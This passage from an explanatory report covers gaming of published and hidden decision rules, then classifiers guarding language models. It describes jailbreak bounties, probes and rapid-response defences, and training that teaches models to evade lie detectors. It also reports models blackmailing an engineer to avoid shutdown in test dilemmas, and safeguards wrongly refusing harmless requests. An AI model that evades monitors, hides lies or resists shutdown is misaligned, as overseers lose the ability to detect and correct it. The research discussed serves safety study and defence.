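where the weight is what the rule pays per unit. Since the researchers had set the weights at random, they could estimate c from how far each behaviour moved. The table shows some of their estimates and the weekly change that each implies for a reward of one US cent per unit, which was about one shilling.

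| Behaviour | Estimated c | Implied change per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 more |

Texts are cheap to send, and a friend can easily send some back. Calls cost more, and to receive one, a person needs somebody else to call. Complex patterns, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

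These estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, people sent 24.5 more texts for each extra cent per text, with a standard error of 16.1, although a test of all the rewarded behaviours together left little doubt that people responded. The highest costs should not be taken literally, because the estimation method shrinks weak responses towards zero, which pushes the cost towards infinity. The online appendix (2026) gives a cost of 184 billion for the share of time people spent near the study's office, which means that the researchers detected almost no response.

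People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. The person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as the person at the 10th. Technical skill explained little of this difference, since people who said they were skilled found it only 9% easier on average.

The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to such rewards. The correlation between these predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. The predictions implied that a call costs 1.4 times as much as a text, but the ratio in the experiment was about 14. Even so, in simulations of a disclosed rule, using the survey's costs gave about four fifths of the improvement from the measured costs when predicting income, but no improvement when predicting intelligence.

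### Fitting the rule to the behaviour it will cause

The researchers used lasso to fit an ordinary rule to people's natural behaviour. Their robust rule is a commitment rule, and it minimises the average of

(target − constant − weight × (natural behaviour + weight / c))²,

with one such weighted term for each behaviour in the rule. The weight appears twice because it determines both how much a behaviour counts and how far people will change it.

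People, like the marketplace's sellers, differ in how easily they can change, so the researchers averaged the error over many possible values of c for each person. Much of the benefit came from this averaging. Without it, their model predicted the rules' performance no better than assuming that nobody would respond.

The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.542 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It ignored texts received but deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that was somewhat harder to manipulate. By the model's estimates, the ordinary rule's deduction for texts sent would make an average person send 11 fewer a week, and the robust rule's would make them send about 3 fewer.

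### What disclosure did to accuracy

The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true traits. It covers all the traits the app predicted, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 (0.08) | $4.64 (0.17) |
| Robust rule | $3.71 (0.07) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3% higher than the hidden ordinary rule's (standard error 4.2 points). Switching to the robust rule therefore reduced the loss from disclosure by 59%. That estimate has a standard error of 18.7 points, so the true reduction could plausibly range from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it.

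The 9.3% figure is the relevant one for a company that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is considering publishing a robust one. Measured against the robust rule's error when that rule is kept secret, the loss is 11%.

The estimates have changed between versions of the paper. The 2020 version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported losses of 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the robust one. The 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6%. The robust rule lost less than half as much as the ordinary one in both versions, which is a safer conclusion than any of the exact percentages.

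The rules were not very accurate to begin with, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. Such a rule has a typical error only about 1.5% lower than paying everyone the same amount, so even a 9% loss would make it worse than having no rule. The overall results include other targets that phone use may predict better, such as how many texts people had sent at the start of the study. For income alone, the robust rule's error was $0.19 lower than the ordinary rule's when the rules were made public, but with fewer than 100 weekly observations for each rule, this could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

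The researchers could also use the measured costs to predict the loss before disclosing anything, and their predictions ranked the rules correctly. They predicted that disclosing the robust rule would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed. But they overestimated the error of the disclosed ordinary rule, predicting $7.78 when it was $4.64. The cap on payments may explain part of the difference, since it limited how much anyone could gain.

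### Would spammers respond like this?

Several features of the experiment probably made disclosure less harmful than it would be for a spam filter. The stakes were small, with average payments under $4 a week when the formula was public. Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to improve. Their challenges varied at random, which gave them less reason to share tricks than people who all face the same filter would have. The participants were also ordinary phone owners, not professional fraudsters.

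However, the calculator made these rules easier to game than most published rules would be. The rules were also linear and used at most three features, so that people could read them on a small screen. Most users would learn nothing from a published moderation classifier with millions of parameters, but an expert could run a copy on their own computer and test disguises until one passed.

The cost formula also suits texts and calls better than words, because a person can send a few more texts or a lot more, but either replaces a word or doesn't. A platform could still use the basic method by randomly varying how much a feature counts in different communities and measuring how quickly people stop using it.

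### What people do when they have to guess

When participants could not see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour across all the targets were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see it. Those trying to look like high earners without seeing the formula seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these estimates are imprecise. Similarly, some video creators disguise words that no platform has banned.

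Keeping the ordinary rule hidden protected its accuracy in this experiment. Its error was $3.78, only 3% higher than the $3.66 in control weeks. But the researchers kept the rule secret better than a company could, because they never gave participants the hidden version of a challenge after showing them the formula for the same target.

Real lenders have had less success keeping their rules secret. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who studied a lender's hidden rule for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In Germany, volunteers have pooled their data to work out how the credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculates its scores.

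### When hiding a rule makes it less accurate

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, give the German example to show that people usually know something about a hidden rule but not everything. They define the price of opacity as

error when people respond to their guess − error when people respond to the true rule.

If the price is positive, the developer would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

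This can happen at the school that admits children by the number of books at home. Since families will buy up to 39 books, its published cut-off of 139 admitted only the deserving ones, who started with at least 100. Suppose the school instead keeps the number secret and families conclude from their neighbours' results that the cut-off is 137. Their guess is two books too low, so it is wrong only for homes with 137 or 138 books. But families with 100 to 136 books now buy just enough to reach 137, and those with 137 or 138 buy none, so the school rejects every deserving family that started with fewer than 139.

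Guessing too high does much less harm. If families think the cut-off is 141, those with 102 or more books buy enough to get in, and only families with 100 or 101 give up. A low guess does so much harm because people who game a rule stop just past where they think the cut-off is. Ghalme and colleagues show that a small mistake about the rule can therefore change the outcome for a much larger group, and that the rule would have accepted these people if it had been public.

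The school is mistaken to raise the cut-off because it expects gaming while withholding the information that deserving families need to reach it. If it knew what families believed, it could choose a cut-off that took those beliefs into account.

The price of opacity can also be negative, as it was in Kenya, where the robust rule's error was $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when disclosed. One likely reason is that the payments had no cut-off, so a slightly wrong guess changed a payment only slightly. Another is that the robust rule mostly reduced the weights on behaviours that were easy to change, and it did not require honest people to do anything extra.

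Most moderation is more like Kenya in this second respect, because most harmless posts pass a filter without any changes. But a sex educator whose videos a filter keeps removing is like the family with 110 books, because she could get them through if she knew what to change.

How well people guess the rule also depends on whom they know. In an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy can disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work by Bechavod and colleagues, in which unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups.

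### How much time does secrecy buy?

The main argument for secrecy is that it slows evaders down, but how much depends on how quickly they learn whether an attempt worked. Suppose a spammer has 20 possible wordings, only one of which passes the filter. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average. If the filter responds within ten seconds, as a chat filter does, the average search takes less than two minutes. If the spammer has to wait a week to learn whether each message got through, the average search takes more than ten weeks, and by then the platform may have retrained the filter. Hiding the rule achieves little if the platform immediately shows people what it has blocked.

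Secrecy also delays only the first person to find a way past the filter, because others can copy the method. Honest users are less likely to test a filter systematically, so they may stay confused for longer than the people it is meant to stop.

Uncertainty about the rule could discourage some gaming. Björkegren and colleagues note that risk-averse people will do less to change their behaviour when they are unsure it will help them. They add that deliberately making a rule confusing defeats a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are being judged.

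### What affected people are entitled to know

European law limits how much a company can keep secret. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions about them. When a platform removes or restricts a post, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user specific reasons, including which rule the post broke and whether software was involved in the decision. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform would not normally owe the pill seller an explanation.

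A platform can give such reasons without publishing its classifier's weights. In the hidden condition in Kenya, participants knew what the app was trying to detect but not how, and the rule remained almost as accurate as in control weeks. A platform could similarly publish its definition of self-harm promotion, with examples of what it allows, and this would probably help honest users more than evaders.

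Explanations of individual decisions reveal more than a published definition does, especially if they identify the words that caused a removal. A single explanation helps a user appeal or correct a mistake. But people can pool thousands of them, as the German volunteers did with their credit data, to reconstruct much of the rule.

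## How do the classifiers that guard language models keep up?

A capable language model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers train models to refuse requests for such help, and many add separate classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Companies that offer models to the public usually keep these classifiers secret, but anyone with an account can send a request and see within seconds whether it gets through. A jailbreak gets a forbidden answer by changing how a request is presented, while the concept the classifier targets, dangerous help, stays the same.

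### Training from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The approach starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

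A language model that has not learnt to refuse then writes requests covering the items on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises them in known ways, without changing their labels. The developers add many ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

The list defines the target concept, and the generated examples present the same forbidden content in many forms. A classifier trained on them has to learn what those forms have in common. It may still fail on a form that the generating model never produced.

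A list also makes it easier to change the policy. A platform that relies on hand-labelled posts has to relabel old ones when its definition changes, but a developer with a list can rewrite it and generate new examples. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 for Claude Fable 5, a model it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

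### The first tests

The 2025 system had one classifier that checked the user's request and another that checked the model's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, the second classifier estimated whether the full answer would be harmful, and it could stop the model partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this fault.

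The early version also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's real traffic than the model did without classifiers, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests using kinds of jailbreaks held back from training, it refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the early version, so they can't show how well the later one would withstand determined people.

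### Judging the answer together with the request

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the older design could pass an answer whose meaning depended on the user's request, because the classifier that read the answers never saw the requests. Roblox's chat filter has a similar problem when a violation is spread over several messages.

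One solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it as the language model writes it. It took 50% more computation to run than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model had to read every answer.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the exchange classifier. This screening classifier checks everything and passes on about 10% of exchanges. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the combination costs

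1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

A mistaken flag from the screening classifier leads to a check by a better classifier instead of a refusal, so the developer can tolerate many mistaken flags. But a disguised attack that the screening classifier misses never reaches the better one. The researchers therefore set the screening threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-team exercises, though this works best against attacks that resemble those.

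### Reading the model's activations

An even cheaper screen uses numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal values called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a probability. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

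Training a probe to work in the middle of an answer is difficult because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening.

To deal with this, the researchers weighted each token in training in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's current score at that token. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless without being penalised for what comes later. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not trigger a refusal.

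On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then handles those exchanges according to a weighted average of the two scores.

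### How much better is the new system?

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure means an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
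| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the 2025 design.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. But at the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about four serious failures, so finding one could partly be luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty only shows what its participants could do in the time they spent, and a well-funded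 attacker may be able to do more.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement must come from something other than the new architecture. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may be refused much more often than the average of one request in 2,000.

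### Learning from a few observed attacks

Someone will probably get past a classifier eventually, however good it is at launch. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers plan for this by watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears.

One captured attack is too little to train a filter on, so researchers in one study had a language model describe the attack's strategy and write up to 1,000 variants that applied it to other forbidden requests. They then retrained a filter on these variants and harmless requests. Using one example of each of six strategies, this method reduced the success rate of attacks with the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of modified versions that were not in the training data by 93.6%.

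Most of the benefit came from the variants. After retraining on the captured examples alone, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, and adding 1,000 variants per strategy reduced it to about 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks, worked well on familiar versions but much worse on modified ones, as expected of a filter that relies on wording.

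The test covered only one round, because the researchers prepared the modified attacks in advance and nobody looked for weaknesses in the updated filter. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the hardest part when an attack leaves no error in the records. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits harms that build up over many exchanges, since blocking a method the next day is too late if a single answer could do serious damage.

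In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Eighteen days after the order, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that a new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not show how well the classifier blocks modified versions, on which the filters in Peng and colleagues' experiment did less well.

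Anthropic says the bypass did little harm because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company attributes this partly to a "safety margin". It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Like the school's raised cut-off, the margin burdens innocent people. A programmer whose harmless question is blocked may not know how to make it look safer.

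The margin for Fable 5 was unusually wide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That upper bound is a hundred times the 0.05% in the table, though a session can contain many requests, and these safeguards covered cybersecurity as well as almost all of biology.

### Defences that write their own rules

Retraining a classifier takes time, so some researchers have tried to build defences that learn without it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, September 2026) describes one for agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks. After each task, a language model acting as a judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a short rule saying what to check for and how to respond. It merges similar rules under more general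 ones, and before each new task it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions, without changing the agent's parameters.

The researchers compared this with four defences that stayed fixed, using two automated attackers that revised their requests after seeing the defended agent's responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attacker succeeded. "Best fixed" is the most successful of the four in each test.

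| Agent's model | Attacker | No defence | Best fixed | Self-updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | A | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | A | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | B | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | A | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | B | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The self-updating defence did best every time, but its advantage varied widely. On DeepSeek's model, attackers succeeded less than a quarter as often as they did against the best fixed defence. On Kimi K3, which resisted attacks better to begin with, the difference was only two to three percentage points.

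These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating, because the defences differ in other ways too. A better comparison ran two copies of the same defence on GLM-5.2 against attacker B, and stopped one from learning after the first 100 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen copy and 9.4% with the copy that kept learning. Most of the improvement came from the rules learned early, but continuing to learn helped. These cumulative rates seem to include the first 100 requests, when the two copies were identical, so the difference afterwards was probably larger.

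Storing general rules also worked better than storing past attacks. On DeepSeek's model, storing earlier successful attacks cut attacker A's success rate from 98% to 42%. Turning those attacks into rules cut it to 28%, and grouping the rules under more general ones cut it to 18%.

The rules make the agent somewhat less useful. When the researchers gave an agent rules learnt from harmful tasks and tested it on harmless ones, its score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it wrongly refused 5.1% of tasks instead of none. Its score was slightly lower, at 63.1%, when it kept learning during the harmless tasks. Some of those tasks included steps that looked harmful out of context, so the judge marked them as failures and the system wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate work.

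A self-updating defence also cannot learn from an attack its judge misses. In these experiments the judge was the same model as the agent, so a disguise that misled the agent might well mislead the judge too. Le and colleagues did not test other judges. They acknowledge that the defence may do worse against attacks very different from those it has already encountered.

### What is hard to disguise?

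For spam, a useful test of a feature was whether changing it would defeat the spammer's purpose. Someone who wants dangerous instructions from a language model can reword the request freely, as long as the model still understands it. The harmful content of the answer is harder to give up, because they need the instructions in some form. This is a good reason for classifiers to check answers as well as requests.

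The content can still be disguised so that the classifier does not recognise it. People who disguise a post have to keep it readable for others, but a requester who chose the disguise already knows how to undo it.

The guarded model's activations may help detect disguised requests. The model has to work out what such a request means to give a useful answer, so its activations may contain that meaning even when a separate classifier can't find it in the text. The probe and the separate classifiers made different mistakes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation also assumes that nobody has trained the model to lower the probe's score.

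A requester also needs useful answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to most of their questions, because they couldn't spot errors. Suppose a project needs ten answers and a classifier has an independent 20% chance of missing each disguised request. The chance of getting all ten on the first try is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the requester retries each blocked request until it gets through, they will need about 50 attempts. The classifier will flag about 40 of them, giving the company plenty of reason to review the account.

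A universal jailbreak removes this protection because one method works for every question, so the misses are no longer independent. The protection also doesn't hold back someone who needs only a single answer, such as how to exploit one software flaw. Disguising a request can make the model's answers less useful, but that may not limit attackers either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some disguises only slightly reduce the capability of the strongest models.

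### Checking who is asking

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask identical questions about a virus, so a classifier that reads only the text must either block both or allow both. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

A company can get around this by using information about the requester. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply through a verification programme.

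A verified identity is much harder to manipulate than wording. A requester can rewrite a question in seconds, but setting up a convincing research organisation takes far longer, and a rejected applicant can't try again a moment later with a different spelling. Verification also lets the company keep stricter filters on the public version, because at least some of the professionals those filters block can get access another way.

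Selling the same model with and without the stricter filters also makes it easier to measure how much the filters reduce performance. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own results from September, the previous guarded version, Fable 5.1, lost 5.1 points on a test called Terminal-Bench because of its cybersecurity safeguards. The test's tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

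Identity is still only correlated with purpose. An approved organisation may employ someone who means harm or have its login details stolen. Verification also favours people at established institutions over students and independent researchers with equally good reasons to ask, and it has to be prepared in advance. The government order in June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

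## What happens when a model is trained on the score of the classifier that judges it?

A classifier can block a language model's harmful answers without changing the model. A developer can also train the model on the classifier's score, so that the model gets a lower reward for each answer the classifier flags. This training can reduce the number of flags either by making the model's answers less harmful or by teaching the model to disguise harmful answers from the classifier.

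### Evasion without intention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, software scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the score penalises answers that a lie detector flags, and a few of the model's lies happen to use a phrasing the detector misses. Those lies aren't penalised, so the algorithm makes that phrasing more common. This can happen without the model planning it or having any information about the detector.

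For a model, the manipulation cost is how hard it is for training to reach a given behaviour. This cost has an exact form when the developer penalises the model for moving away from its original version, as many do. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where β is the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from the original ones. If the original model gave a certain kind of answer with probability p, switching entirely to that kind costs at least β × ln(1/p). Behaviour that was already common is therefore cheap to reach, and rare behaviour is expensive.

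In an invented example, a model tells the truth half the time before training. Nearly all its other answers are lies that the detector catches, but one answer in 1,000 is a lie that it misses. The truth earns 1 point, a caught lie −1 and a missed lie 2. After a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model, a model that told only the truth would score 1 − 0.69β, and one that told only missed lies would score 2 − 6.9β. The second scores higher if β is below about 0.16. The highest-scoring model mixes the three kinds of answer in proportion to p × exp(reward/β), where p is each kind's share before training. Missed lies make up 98% of its answers when β is 0.1 and 5% when β is 0.3.

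This calculation assumes that training finds the best possible model. In practice, the algorithm can't reward an answer that the model never produces, so training may not find a rare disguise.

### When a rising score stops meaning better answers

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer a model writes during training, so they train a reward model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, measured what happens as training on such a score continues. The researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges to measure the true quality of models trained on the score of an imperfect proxy reward model. As training went on, the proxy's score rose, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

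*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The table uses invented values, a = 3 and b = 1.

| Distance from the original model, d | Gold score |
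|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 (the peak) |
| 12 | 6.2 |
| 20.1 | 0 |

The formula implies that the whole gain is lost by the time the model is 2.7 times as far from the original as it was at the peak, whatever the values of a and b. The gain probably appears and then disappears because writing better answers is at first the easiest way to raise the proxy's score, while later increases in the score come more and more from the proxy's mistakes. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the turning point can be measured, but the developer sees only the proxy's score and cannot tell from it when the model has passed that point.

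The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in quality with methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Another curve fitted the results about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Such training often exploits answer length, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

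*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much performance a developer can still achieve despite overoptimisation, rather than what causes it. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their results to work out how much further to train after collecting twice as many human judgements.

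### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a classifier that detects lies makes a model more honest or better at hiding them. They imagined a company with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice that it is a lie, while expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. The company uses the expensive reviewers to label a few answers, trains a lie detector on those labels, and then sends the expensive reviewers only the answers the detector flags.

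The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a true answer and a false one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident and the false one denies it. The researchers used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

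Simulated reviewers then chose between the true and false answers to the remaining questions. As in the invented example, a missed lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a caught lie −1. The reviewers preferred a missed lie to the truth about 73% of the time. (The paper says that they preferred a caught lie about 5% of the time, but its formula gives 12%.)

Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices with two algorithms. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight new answers to each question and a reward model scored them. DPO used only the fixed pairs, so the model never tried answers of its own. The table shows three of the trained models, tested on the same 100 questions.

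| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Llama had lied in about 22% of its answers before this training, often because the background information described outsiders forcing it to lie. Two of the three models therefore seem to have become more honest, even though an undetected lie still earned a higher reward than a truthful answer.

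Lying earned more points than telling the truth only for a model that told the kinds of lies the detector missed. If a detector catches a share r of all lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3r points on average. When r is 57%, that is 0.29 points, less than the 1 point for the truth. The model that lied 93% of the time did tell lies the detector missed, since nearly all of its answers scored below the detector's cut-off.

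### What decided between honesty and evasion

With GRPO, the rate of lying changed abruptly with the detector's accuracy. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in most of their answers. (The paper gives several values for this threshold, between 60% and 75%.) With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

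Training still rewards evasion when the detector is accurate, but few lies evade it. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 95% misses 3,000, and one that catches 57% misses about 26,000. A reward model trained on few missed lies can't easily learn what they have in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave a second reward model the exact points for every answer, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before training produced an honest model, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

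Cundy and Gleave raise the possibility that a detector accurate enough for one model may not be accurate enough for a more capable one that learns the detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. But they also found that the detectors worked slightly better on larger models, which would help the developer. Their training experiments on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

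At least for GRPO, the result also depended on the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, but when the penalty's coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At the weakest penalty, every answer followed one template, with the words "Initial reports suggest" near the start. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

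A model trained with DPO can't experiment with its own answers, so it is less likely to learn how to fool a detector, but it also usually learns the intended task less well. Cundy and Gleave's dataset had no measure of how useful an answer was, so we can't tell from their study how much usefulness a developer would give up by using DPO.

The researchers also tried a cheaper procedure in which nobody checked the flags and every flagged answer lost points, even if it was true. With a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of true answers, this would save 48,600 expensive reviews. In early results, the procedure performed similarly to the main one until the detector caught more than about 90% of lies. Above that rate, lying increased again. To catch more than 99% of lies, the detector had to flag over 10% of true answers. Penalties on true answers may have given the reward model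 extra information about what the detector flags.

Some details of the experiment limit what it can show about real training. Half of the answers in the dataset were lies, the simulated reviewers always favoured lies that got past the detector, and Meta had already trained the original model to be honest. The detector was also a probe on the original model's activations, not on those of the model in training. Training could therefore teach the new model to word its lies so that the detector missed them, but it put no pressure on how the new model represented a lie internally. Penalising the new model based on a probe of its own activations would create that pressure, but the study doesn't test how the model would respond.

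Training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can also teach the model to conceal its plans instead of giving them up.

### Passing a test without improving elsewhere

Training can also make a test less informative without teaching a model to disguise anything. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three such tests.

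The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to those in the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that the assistant had behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts under extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values. Training on these transcripts with the instructions removed lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of many other situations.

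In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with reasons. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate on the original tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas had. Of the models the researchers compared, the one trained on advice also had the best overall result in the audit.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left this step out, the rate was 19% instead of 1%. They believe the reasons carried over to new situations better than the actions alone. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

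A model can behave well in a set of dilemmas for many different reasons, and examples of good behaviour don't determine which reason it learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training models on documents about their intended values before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

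The problem remains despite these methods. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

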